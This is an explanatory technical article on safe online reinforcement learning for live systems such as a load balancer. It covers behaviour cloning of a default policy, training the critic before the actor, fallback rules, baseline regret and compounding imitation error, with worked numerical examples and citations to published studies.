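# Safe online reinforcement learning in live systems: copying the default policy and training the critic before the actor

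## Learning on a system that is already in use

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, using a numerical score for each one. Most training happens in a simulator, where a bad decision only wastes computing time. Some engineers instead train the program on a live system, one in real use, where a bad decision harms the users or the equipment. A live system usually already has a working controller, often a set of hand-written rules. This controller is the default policy, also called the baseline, the heuristic or the expert. Safe online reinforcement learning aims to improve on the default policy while the system keeps running, without first doing much worse. One method starts the learner as a copy of the default policy, then trains the part that judges actions (the critic) before changing the part that chooses them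 (the actor).

### A load balancer as the running example

A load balancer stands in front of a group of servers and decides which of them gets each incoming web request. A simple rule is to send every request to the server with the shortest queue. This rule is reliable because long queues eventually drain as long as the servers together can work faster than requests arrive. But it doesn't help a request stuck behind a slow one. Operators often respond by "hedging", or sending a duplicate to another server if no reply comes within a set time. The best timeout changes with traffic, because a short one helps when traffic is light but floods the servers with duplicates when it is heavy.

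Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, turned this into a learning problem with ten simulated servers. The state $s_t$ is the information available at decision number $t$: the length of every queue, and a record of which servers already hold the request. The action $a_t$ is a pair, namely the server that gets the request and the timeout before a duplicate goes out. The reward $r_t$ is the score:

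$$r_t = -(\tau_t - \tau_{t-1})\,M_t$$

where $\tau_t$ is the clock time at step $t$ and $M_t$ is the number of unfinished requests. If 5 milliseconds pass with 40 requests unfinished, the reward is −200. Each unfinished request adds its own waiting time to the penalty, so over a long run the penalties sum to the total response time, which is what the operator wants to keep low.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The shortest-queue rule is a policy that puts all the probability on one server. A neural network that takes the queue lengths as input and outputs probabilities is also a policy, and training can change its weights $\theta$.

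A single reward is a poor guide to a good decision, because a duplicate sent now may lengthen the queues a second later. The learner therefore maximises the return, a sum of future rewards in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

$$R_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} \gamma^l\, r_{t+l}$$

Rewards much further than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps in the future carry little weight. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022), Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues simulated a similar request proxy that picked a new hedging timeout every half second. They set $\gamma$ to 0.9, which gives a horizon of about ten decisions, or five seconds.

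Two value functions predict the return. $V$ is the expected return from a state when the policy makes every decision. $Q$ is the expected return when the first action is $a$ and the policy makes every decision after that. The advantage $A$ is the difference between them:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_t \mid s_t = s\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a\right]$$

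$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose $V$ is −1,000 in some state, and sending the request to server 3 has a $Q$ of −900. The advantage is +100, so the learner should choose server 3 more often in states like that one. An advantage is always relative to a particular policy, and its average over that policy's own choices is zero.

### Actor and critic

Nobody knows these values in advance, so the learner has to estimate them. An actor-critic method uses two networks. The actor is the learned policy and chooses the actions. The critic predicts future reward, as $V$ or $Q$, and its predictions guide the actor's updates. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, trace this design back to policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and using the evaluation to improve it. On large problems it is impractical to finish either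 step before starting the other. Both networks therefore train at the same time, and the actor is updated using predictions from a critic that is still learning.

A critic of the $V$ kind can learn from its own prediction error, which compares one prediction with the reward that followed plus the next prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

When $V$ is accurate, $\delta_t$ equals the advantage of the action on average. When $V$ is wrong, the estimate can be biased. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, regard bias as more dangerous than noise, because even unlimited data may not cure it. The actor's weights then move in the direction

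$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. Actions with a positive estimate become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Once training ends the critic has no further use, and, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the finished controller runs without it.

Algorithms of this family differ in the data they can use. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is on-policy: it learns from decisions that the current actor has just made. It runs the actor for a fixed number of steps, estimates the advantages with a learned $V$, makes several passes over the batch, and then collects a fresh one. To keep a single batch from moving the actor too far, PPO maximises a clipped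 objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

$\rho_t$ is the probability that the updated actor gives to an action, divided by its probability when the batch was collected. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops increasing once a good action has become 20 per cent more likely than before, or a bad one 20 per cent less likely. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score with clipping was 0.82. Without clipping it was −0.39, largely because on one task the actor ended up far worse than its random starting policy. Clipping discourages large updates, but their direction still depends on the critic.

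Off-policy methods can learn from decisions that some other policy made. They keep each state, action, reward and next state in a store, the replay buffer, and draw on it again and again. In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the work of Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, the critic learns to match the target

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q'\!\left(s_{t+1},\, \mu'(s_{t+1})\right)$$

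Here $\mu$ is the actor, which outputs one action instead of probabilities, and the primes mark slowly updated copies of the actor and critic that keep the target steady. Training shifts the actor's output in the direction that raises $Q$. Random noise added to each action provides exploration.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues, also learns from a replay buffer, but its actor outputs probabilities and its objective includes a bonus for acting unpredictably. At each step SAC maximises $r_t + \alpha \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))$, where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random the policy is in that state and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. The bonus helps the learner discover better actions, but on a live system it also rewards some experimenting on users.

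On-policy learning needs many real decisions. The on-policy learner in Hamadanian and colleagues' proxy took about 728,000 samples to converge for one traffic pattern, or more than four days of continuous service at two decisions a second. Off-policy learning learns more from each decision and can use a default policy's logs, but its training is more prone to instability. In the same experiments, its results were very sensitive to which old data the buffer kept.

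### Why mistakes cost more on a live system

All of these algorithms have to try actions whose results they cannot yet predict. This is harmless in a simulator, but Mao and colleagues point out that mistakes on a running service are dangerous and can also block further learning by creating a queue of requests that the learner never clears.

Hamadanian and colleagues saw this happen in some of their simulated runs without safeguards, where the queues grew past tens of thousands of jobs. Beyond a certain queue length, every job takes longer than the longest timeout, 300 milliseconds, so the proxy duplicates every job and the duplicates lengthen the queues. Only switching off hedging would drain the backlog, but the queues keep growing while the learner is still finding this out, so it never spends long enough in similar states to learn what works there.

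Real users can make the spiral worse. All Things Distributed's *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (2023) describes how clients retry when a system slows down, which slows it further. AWS's engineering guidance, *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues*, adds that a long backlog can leave servers working on requests whose senders have already given up.

In *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*, Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024) used the term "extrapolation loop" for the general pattern in which a neural network chooses poor actions in states unlike those it has trained on, and those actions push the system further into such states. Simulated training breaks the loop by occasionally resetting the queues, but resetting them on a live network is impractical or impossible.

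Early feedback is also too faint to correct the learner in time. If a server must choose between two queues, serving an empty one while the other holds jobs is a mistake, but it may leave the state unchanged and look harmless. A sensible choice can look bad because a new job arrived at the same moment. Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, examined the advantage estimates of a PPO learner on this problem before its first update. Across 20 trials, the mistake registered as bad by only 0.09 standard deviations. The learner must repeat the mistake many times to learn from a signal that weak, and the neglected queue grows each time.

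Hamadanian and colleagues trained policies offline on one service's traffic, using a simulator that was perfect by construction, and then tested them on the traffic of other services. The slowest requests took longer whenever the two workloads differed, even when they looked alike. A policy has to learn from current traffic to suit it, which is the reason to train on the live system rather than only in a simulator.

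### The schedule in four steps

The shortest-queue rule may be far from optimal, but it is stable, meaning that it keeps the queues finite whenever the servers have enough capacity. A learner that starts from this rule can skip the random stage in which queues grow without limit. The schedule has four steps.

1. Clone the default policy. Engineers record the states that the shortest-queue rule meets and the actions it picks, and train the actor to reproduce them. This supervised training is behaviour cloning, and its product is the cloned policy.
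2. Freeze the actor and train the critic. The cloned policy runs the load balancer with fixed weights while the critic learns to predict the results. This period is the critic warm-up, or "burn-in" in some papers, and its purpose is to keep an untrained critic from steering a good copy away from behaviour that works.
3. Release the actor gradually. The actor's weights begin to change, with limits on how fast they may do so. Any improvement over the default policy has to come from this step, and most of the new risk comes with it.
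4. Keep a fallback. A rule returns control to the shortest-queue policy when a danger condition is met, such as a queue reaching 100 requests, the threshold in Mao and colleagues' load balancer. The fallback needs to be in place from the moment the cloned policy takes over, because even the copy can err.

### Measuring safety and efficiency

Five measures show how well a method of this kind has done.

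| Measure | Meaning | On the load balancer |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and length of the initial drop | How far performance falls below the starting policy early in training, and how long it takes to recover | Rise in response time after learning begins, and hours until it is back to normal |
| Violation rate | Share of decisions or time in which the system breaks a stated limit | Share of time with a queue of 100 requests or more |
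| Baseline regret | Total reward lost during learning, compared with leaving the default policy in charge | Extra waiting time, summed over all requests |
| Final performance | Average reward at the end of training | Response time under the finished policy |
| Number of interactions | Real decisions needed to reach a given level | Half-second timeout choices, in Hamadanian and colleagues' version |

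Baseline regret needs a closer definition, because a learner that does badly at first may later earn more than the default policy would have. Dey, Pendurkar and colleagues (2022), in *A Joint Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reduced Baseline Regret*, count only the shortfalls:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \max\left(r^b_t - r_t,\ 0\right)\right]$$

where $r^b_t$ is the default policy's reward at step $t$. Say the default policy earns −10 at every step, while the learner earns −30 for 100 steps and then −8 for the next 1,000. By plain subtraction the early loss of 2,000 and the later gain of 2,000 cancel out. By this formula the regret is 2,000, which is nearer to the experience of the users who had to wait. The formula also charges for unsteadiness. Two runs of the same erratic policy will show some regret against each other, since the lucky steps never offset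 the unlucky ones.

Either version requires knowing what reward the default policy would have earned. An operator cannot run the same request through both policies without one affecting the other, so they have to estimate the comparison, for instance by leaving part of the traffic on the default policy.

A method can reach excellent final performance in few interactions and still cause a large initial drop in performance, frequent violations and high baseline regret. Dey and colleagues compared ordinary SAC with a version that leaves an existing controller in charge while the learner's uncertainty is high. Their tasks ranged from balancing a simulated pendulum to driving a small real car around a track. Ordinary SAC's final performance was no better than the protected version's, and its baseline regret ranged from 8 times as high on the pendulum to 400 times as high on the car.

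The ranking of algorithms can depend on which part of training is scored. On 49 Atari games, Schulman and colleagues found PPO best on 30 and ACER on 18 when they averaged reward over all of training. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER was best on 28 and PPO on 19. Some published learning curves also leave out the reward lost to exploration. Lillicrap and colleagues, for example, tested DDPG at intervals with the exploration noise switched off. That is a fair test of what the actor has learned, but the users of a live system would be served by the noisy version.

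## Copying the default policy into a neural network

A hand-written rule has no weights, so reinforcement learning cannot adjust it. Engineers can keep the rule and train a network to add a correction to the rule's output. Behaviour cloning instead trains a network to imitate the rule and make the whole decision itself. Reinforcement learning can then change the network's action in any state.

### Logging, fitting and checking

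The engineers first log the state and the action each time the load balancer's rule makes a decision. This is enough for cloning, but storing the reward and the next state as well lets the critic learn from the log later. The log should cover busy hours as well as quiet ones, because a network trained only on short queues has no examples of what the rule does when queues are long.

Unlike a human teacher, a program can produce as many of these examples as needed. *Distributed Dexterous Manipulation with Spatially Conditioned Multi-Agent Transformers* (2026) describes a system of 64 small robots. People could not steer that many at once, so a scripted controller guided by a camera produced the training examples.

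The engineers then fit the actor to the log $\mathcal{D}$. For a choice among options, such as the server, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The loss for a decision is 0.69 if the network gives the rule's chosen server a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if the probability is 0.99. *Hybrid Learning for Cold-Start-Aware Microservice Scheduling in Dynamic Edge Environments* (2025) used this loss to copy an expert scheduler, which assigns the small components of an application to computers, and then initialized a SAC actor with the copy's weights.

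For an actor that outputs a single number, such as a timeout, the usual loss is the squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[(\mu_\theta(s) - a)^2\right]$$

The load balancer needs both losses, and their scales differ. A timeout that is wrong by 20 milliseconds adds 400 to the squared error, which would far outweigh the loss for the server choice unless the engineers rescale one of the two losses.

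The next step is to test the network on logs held out from training. These should come from different days than the training logs, because decisions a millisecond apart are nearly identical and would make the test too easy. A high average score can also hide errors that are concentrated in busy periods. If the copy agrees with the rule on 99.9 per cent of a million decisions, it disagrees on 1,000. If those all fall in a traffic peak of 2,000 decisions, the copy is wrong half the time when accuracy matters most. Breaking the results down by load would expose this, as would weighting each disagreement by its consequences, since choosing the second-shortest queue is usually harmless, unlike choosing the longest.

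In the last check before the copy takes over, the rule still controls the system while the copy receives the same live inputs. The engineers record the copy's outputs without acting on them. This can reveal a sensor that reports in different units from the log, or a network too slow to respond in time, but not what would have happened if the system had acted on the copy's outputs.

### Choosing how widely the copy samples

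The shortest-queue rule always makes the same choice in the same state. A reinforcement learner has to try alternatives, so its actor needs some randomness that the rule never had. For a numerical action, the standard method is to add random noise to the copy's output, as DDPG does. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the formula:

$$a_t = \mu_\theta(s_t) + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

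The standard deviation $\sigma$ is the action spread. Suppose the rule sets a timeout of 50 milliseconds. With a spread of 5, about 95 per cent of the copy's timeouts lie between 40 and 60 milliseconds. With a spread of 25, about one in six is below 25 milliseconds, short enough to cause many needless duplicates, and a few are negative unless the engineers clip them. The average timeout is the same in both cases, so a test of the average output would not show which copy is safer.

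The log of a deterministic rule cannot supply a sensible spread. The negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian actor is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{(a - \mu_\theta(s))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma + \text{constant}$$

With $\sigma$ fixed, minimising this loss is the same as minimising the squared error. If training can also change $\sigma$, the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the copy becomes more exact and $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that learning $\sigma$ from demonstrations of robot tasks made training very unstable. Its Gaussian actors therefore used a fixed $\sigma$ during cloning. In later reinforcement learning, $\sigma$ could vary between 0.01 and 0.2, and sampled actions had to stay within three standard deviations of the mean.

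The spread raises the average cost from the first decision, before any learning. *Expert-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Sample-Efficient Control of Dynamical Systems* (Manna, Naha and Adib Yaghmaie, 2025) derives the increase for linear systems whose cost is quadratic in the state and the action. For a single action whose square has weight $r$, the noise directly adds $\tfrac{1}{2} r \sigma^2$ to the average cost. It also disturbs later states, which adds more. Both effects grow with $\sigma^2$, so halving the spread cuts the extra cost to a quarter. A load balancer is not linear, and close to overload a few bad timeouts could raise the cost far more than this formula suggests.

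When the actor chooses among servers, its probabilities determine how widely its choices spread. A copy that gives the shortest queue a probability of 0.99 sends 10 of every 1,000 requests to other servers. Always choosing the most probable server would remove this risk, but it would also end exploration. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) describes the common practice of training a random policy and then deploying its deterministic version, but on a live system training and deployment happen at the same time.

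However, a very small spread slows learning. On two simulated robot tasks, *Proximal Policy Optimization via Enhanced Exploration Efficiency* (2020) found that PPO with a smaller initial spread did better for the first 13 per cent of training on one task and the first 2 per cent on the other, but then settled on a worse policy. A small spread also makes the actor more sensitive to each update, because the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ with respect to the mean grows as $1/\sigma$.

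Another approach is to vary the spread by state. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, showed that when demonstrations are few, a plain clone may give zero probability to an action that the demonstrator would sometimes take. Running the clone then never reveals what that action is worth. Adding the same noise everywhere solves this but spoils decisions that the clone already gets right, so the noise must be slight and the missing action may take a very long time to appear. Their method adds noise only where the log is thin. In a simple case with $A$ possible actions, it mixes the clone with a policy that gives action $a$ the probability

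$$\frac{n(s,a) + 1}{n(s) + A}$$

where $n(s)$ counts the visits to state $s$ in the log and $n(s,a)$ counts the times the demonstrator chose $a$ there. With ten servers, a state seen 990 times with the same choice each time gives that choice 0.991. A state seen once gives it only 0.18.

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots and a real robot arm. In one simulated test, they gave 1,000 practice runs to a method that samples several actions and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. Starting from the new kind of clone instead of a plain one raised the method's success rate from 59 to 74 per cent at lifting an object, and from 45 to 52 per cent on a harder task. The clones learned from demonstrations by people, and we don't know what those people would have done in unrecorded states. A rule, by contrast, is a program, so engineers can run it to see what it would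 do in any state. On a live system, this is safer than experimenting in the states that the log covers worst.

### Compounding error

The tests on held-out logs and live inputs both measure errors in states that the rule produced. Once the copy controls the system, its own actions determine which states come next, and one mistake can start the extrapolation loop that Wigmore and colleagues described. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length.

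Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as follows. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the copy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the original $\pi^*$ in the states that the original visits. Let $T$ be the number of decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. Then

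$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

Take $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$. If each mistake affected only its own decision, the copy would make $\varepsilon T = 0.1$ mistakes on average. But the chance of at least one mistake in 100 decisions is about 10 per cent, and in the worst case a mistake ruins everything after it. With about 50 decisions left on average, the expected damage is close to 5. The bound allows 10. Ross and colleagues point to a known problem, predicting a sequence one item at a time, in which the expected number of mistakes can reach

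$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

For the same numbers this comes to 4.7, or 47 times the figure for isolated mistakes.

Most systems are more forgiving. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the original takes over straight afterwards. If $\varepsilon$ is the rate of disagreement in the states that the copy itself visits, the bound becomes

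$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,\varepsilon T$$

With $u = 1$, this is the $\varepsilon T$ bound, and the extra cost in the example is at most 0.1. A load balancer in light traffic has a small $u$, because a misplaced request adds one job to a queue and the rule then sends requests to the other queues until they catch up. Near overload, the effects of a mistake can last much longer. If $u$ grows in proportion to $T$, the second bound is no better than the first.

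To use the second bound, the copy has to be accurate in its own states. Ross and colleagues' method for achieving this is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The rule runs the system, and its log trains the first copy.
2. The copy runs the system, while the rule works out what it would have done in each state.
3. The engineers add these states and answers to the log and train a new copy on all of it.
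4. They repeat the second and third steps, and keep the copy that does best in validation.

Having a person label every state is expensive, but a rule can do it at almost no cost. The second step is difficult on a live system because it puts an imperfect copy in charge of real requests. DAgger can let the original policy make a share of the decisions, starting at 100 per cent and falling with each round. Engineers could also run the early rounds in a simulator, or on a small part of the traffic with the fallback in place.

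*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning alone can do better than the $T^2$ bound suggests. It assumes that the original is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step, and that the network can represent it exactly. For a given number of recorded runs, the performance shortfall of a clone trained with the negative log-likelihood then grows only in proportion to $T$. The proof limits the chance that the copy departs from the original anywhere in a run, instead of counting mistakes one decision at a time. A departure adds at most $T$ to the shortfall, and longer recorded runs give the network more decisions to learn from, which lowers $\varepsilon$. Without further assumptions, methods such as DAgger cannot improve on this. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not increase the clones' relative shortfall.

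The shortest-queue rule fits these conditions well, so a large and varied log may be enough for copying the choice of server. Timeouts are harder to copy because they are numbers. A network almost never reproduces a number exactly, so the probability of disagreement is useless as a measure of error. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth copy's error can grow exponentially with $T$, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. Adding the same noise in every state does not help. In a simulation of one such system, all the learned policies eventually did worse than applying no control.

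These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and the same work shows that plain cloning avoids the problem when the original policy keeps the system stable and its recorded states are sufficiently spread out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies, collecting more varied data and using policies that commit to several actions at a time. For the load balancer, the engineers can more simply restrict the timeout to a short list of values, which makes setting it a choice among options again.

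### Inputs the network lacks

Both kinds of analysis assume that the network could in principle copy the original controller. It can't if the controller used information or memory that the network lacks. Suppose a timeout rule switches from 20 to 200 milliseconds after three busy seconds in a row, and switches back only after a long quiet spell. The network receives the current queue lengths but not the rule's memory of the last few seconds, so the same queue lengths can occur with either timeout.

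If the log contains the two timeouts equally often for some set of queue lengths, the squared error is smallest when the copy outputs 110 milliseconds, a timeout that the rule never uses. If the copy instead chooses between the two timeouts and is trained with the negative log-likelihood, it picks each half the time and the loss stays at 0.69. More data doesn't improve either result. More generally, *RAIL* (2026) states that exact copying is possible if the original's action depends only on what the copy can observe. If the original acts differently in two states that look the same to the copy, and such states occur with any regularity, the lowest achievable loss is above zero.

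*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates this with an expert who knows which of several doors hides the best reward and always opens it. A copy without that knowledge averages over the possibilities and can end up choosing at random. It also can't learn from the expert how to find the best door. As *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) explains, an expert who already has the information never demonstrates the exploration the copy would need.

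If the loss stays high however large the log becomes, this suggests that the network is missing inputs. The engineers can search the log for entries with the same inputs but different actions. Some will be harmless ties, where two queues were equally short and the rule picked either. For the rest, the best remedy is to give the network the missing variable, such as the rule's timer. If that isn't possible, a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier inputs, may be able to reconstruct the variable. The microservice scheduler in *Hybrid Learning* includes a recurrent network.

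### Effects on later learning

A good clone performs about as well as the default policy, which makes it an acceptable starting point. It also keeps the system in ordinary working states, so the critic gets useful data. But neither cloning loss contains a reward, so cloning cannot find improvements. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite a proof that, without reward data, no other method can in general perform appreciably better using the same log. Cloning also gives no estimate of $V$ or $Q$, and it does not ensure sensible behaviour in states missing from the log. The robot array needed a separate initial critic, trained alongside its clone, and that critic learned to predict only the immediate reward.

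Recent experiments show that starting from a copied policy speeds up later learning. In *TempoNet*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot on a simulated eight-core computer with a recorded industrial workload of 600 tasks. Their scheduler, also called TempoNet, chooses which task runs next. They first trained its network to copy 50,000 steps of a standard rule that always runs the task with the earliest deadline.

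| Start | Episodes until 85 per cent of deadlines met | Final share of deadlines met | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 92 | 89.2 per cent | 4.2 hours |
| Cloned from the rule | 51 | 89.5 per cent | 2.3 hours |

Cloning cut the number of episodes by 45 per cent and left the final result almost unchanged. The copied rule performed poorly in an industrial comparison elsewhere in the paper, where it met the deadlines of only 21 per cent of the most critical tasks. A default policy may therefore be worth copying even when it is far from the best available. The pilot is limited evidence for live systems, though, because TempoNet learns action values without a separate actor, and the results don't include how many deadlines it missed early in training. The paper's captions also label some of its other plots as synthetic, to be replaced with measurements.

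*Rainbow-DemoRL* (Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov, 2026) is a broader comparison of ways to use demonstrations. It covers three simulated tasks (picking up, pushing and stacking cubes) and two models of robot arm. The 5,000 to 10,000 recorded runs for each task all came from a trained reinforcement learner, not a hand-written rule. Some methods put these runs in the replay buffer, some used them to pretrain the actor or critic, and others used a pretrained policy to suggest actions during training. The researchers tested the methods separately and in combination, with SAC as the learner and three random seeds for each setting.

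The fastest combination put the demonstrations in the replay buffer and started from a cloned actor and an untrained critic. Cloning was the only form of pretraining that helped consistently across the combinations. One method that also pretrained the critic did slightly better than cloning when each was used alone, but it lost this advantage when combined with other techniques. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a critic pretrained to be cautious starts with values on the wrong scale and needs many new samples to correct them. No form of pretraining alone made learning as fast as putting the demonstrations in the buffer did.

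The study measured the area under the success-rate curve over the whole of training, so its result is weak evidence against training the critic first. A learner that ruins its cloned policy in the first few thousand steps but recovers quickly loses little on that score, though its baseline regret may be large.

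## How an untrained critic damages a copied policy

Behaviour cloning trains the actor but not the critic. When reinforcement learning begins, the load balancer has a good actor, but the actor's updates depend on a critic whose weights are still random. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) warns that this may make even a perfect policy worse. *PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) reports a rapid drop in performance of this kind in a cloned policy that searched virtual houses for objects.

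Training a critic on the demonstrations doesn't always help. Ramrakhya and colleagues used human demonstrations that showed only successful searches, so a critic trained on them would have been far too optimistic. A load balancer's log is better here because it includes the hours when the default policy did badly.

An untrained critic damages the copied policy differently depending on the algorithm, because DDPG and SAC update the policy using the slope of the critic's prediction, while PPO uses advantages calculated from that prediction.

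### Following a random slope

In DDPG, as Lillicrap and colleagues define it, the actor's weights move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\ \nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)\right]$$

The first factor, the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action, gives the direction in which the action should change. The second gives the change in the weights that would move the action that way. The reward appears in neither factor, so it affects the actor only through the critic. If the critic is random, the update contains no information about the task.

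Suppose a system has one state and one decision, which is to choose a number $a$, and the true value of that choice is $-(a-1)^2$. The best action is $a = 1$, and the copy already chooses it. The true slope there is zero, so an accurate critic would not change the copy. A random critic has some other slope at that point. A slope of +0.001 would make the actor raise $a$ and a slope of −0.001 would make it lower $a$, and either change reduces the reward. A poor copy at $a = 0$ would have an even chance of moving in the right direction, so a random direction is most harmful to a copy that is already good.

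A slope of 0.001 looks too small to matter. With ordinary gradient steps and Lillicrap and colleagues' actor learning rate of 0.0001, a thousand updates would move $a$ by only 0.0001. They also gave the critic's last layer very small initial weights, which kept its first predictions near zero. But they trained both networks with Adam, a widely used optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*. Its step is

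$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient and $\hat v$ is a running average of its square. If the gradient shrinks by a factor of 1,000, so do $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$, and the step stays the same. (A tiny constant in the denominator changes this only for gradients close to zero.) If $a$ were itself the weight, Adam would move it by about 0.0001 at every update. A thousand updates would take it to 1.1, at a cost of 0.01, and 5,000 would take it to 1.5, at a cost of 0.25.

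A network's output can change by much more than any single weight does, because Adam updates all the weights at once. Lillicrap and colleagues' actor had 300 units in its last hidden layer. If their outputs average 1 and Adam changes each weight by 0.0001, a single update to the last layer's weights can shift the actor's raw output by 0.03.

Kingma and Ba point out that Adam's steps shrink when successive gradients disagree. This protects the actor against noise, but not against an untrained critic, because the critic's slope in a given state is wrong in the same way each time that state comes up, until training changes the critic.

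SAC has the same weakness, and its entropy bonus adds another. In the first version of the algorithm, from *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), the actor's update combines the slope of $Q$ with this bonus. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions to counter overestimation, but that prediction is still random when both critics are untrained.

In the one-state example, suppose the SAC actor's actions have a mean of 1 and a spread of $\sigma$. Their average true value is $-\sigma^2$. Apart from a constant, SAC therefore maximises

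$$-\sigma^2 + \alpha \log \sigma$$

which is highest at $\sigma = \sqrt{\alpha/2}$, or 0.1 if the entropy weight $\alpha$ is 0.02. A new critic that predicts almost the same value for every action supplies no $-\sigma^2$ term. Only the entropy bonus is left, and the spread keeps growing until the critic has learned that distant actions are costly. Haarnoja and colleagues saw a related effect when they scaled down the rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. The policy became nearly uniform and its performance fell substantially.

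The critic trains at the same time as the actor, and in DDPG its learning rate is ten times as high. But it can predict rewards accurately before it has learned the correct slope. Suppose the copy's actions have a spread of 0.1 around $a = 1$, so that their average value is −0.01. A critic that predicts −0.01 for every action has a typical error of 0.0141. Adding a wrong slope of 0.05 to its predictions raises the error only to 0.0150, and ordinary noise in the rewards would easily hide the difference. The slope is hard to learn because the copy's actions vary so little. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, argue that a critic trained on one narrow policy predicts roughly the value of the state, with little distinction between actions.

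Some recent experiments suggest that an untrained critic need not do serious harm. Dong and colleagues gave the same pretrained policy either a pretrained or a random critic on six simulated robot tasks. Pretraining the critic helped little or not at all, and it slowed learning on several tasks. However, their algorithm, EXPO, never sends the critic's gradient through the pretrained policy. A small second network proposes a limited correction to each action, and the system carries out the candidate with the highest predicted value. If the limit were 0.1 in the one-state example, a bad correction to $a = 1$ could lower the reward by at most 0.01.

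In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began by training a new critic on recorded data for a period equal to 0.5 per cent of training. They expected its gradients to harm the cloned actor, but letting it influence the actor during that period generally improved later learning, most clearly on the harder tasks. Their actor's loss also included a penalty for moving away from a cloned policy. Both studies therefore suggest that a random critic is much less dangerous when something else keeps the actor near the copy, which plain DDPG and SAC do not do.

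### Errors in the advantage

PPO updates the actor using an estimated advantage, not the slope of the critic. In the simplest version, which Ramrakhya and colleagues used, the advantage is the observed return minus the critic's prediction, $\hat A_t = R_t - V(s_t)$. The actor therefore learns directly from the reward, and a wrong prediction has a less obvious effect.

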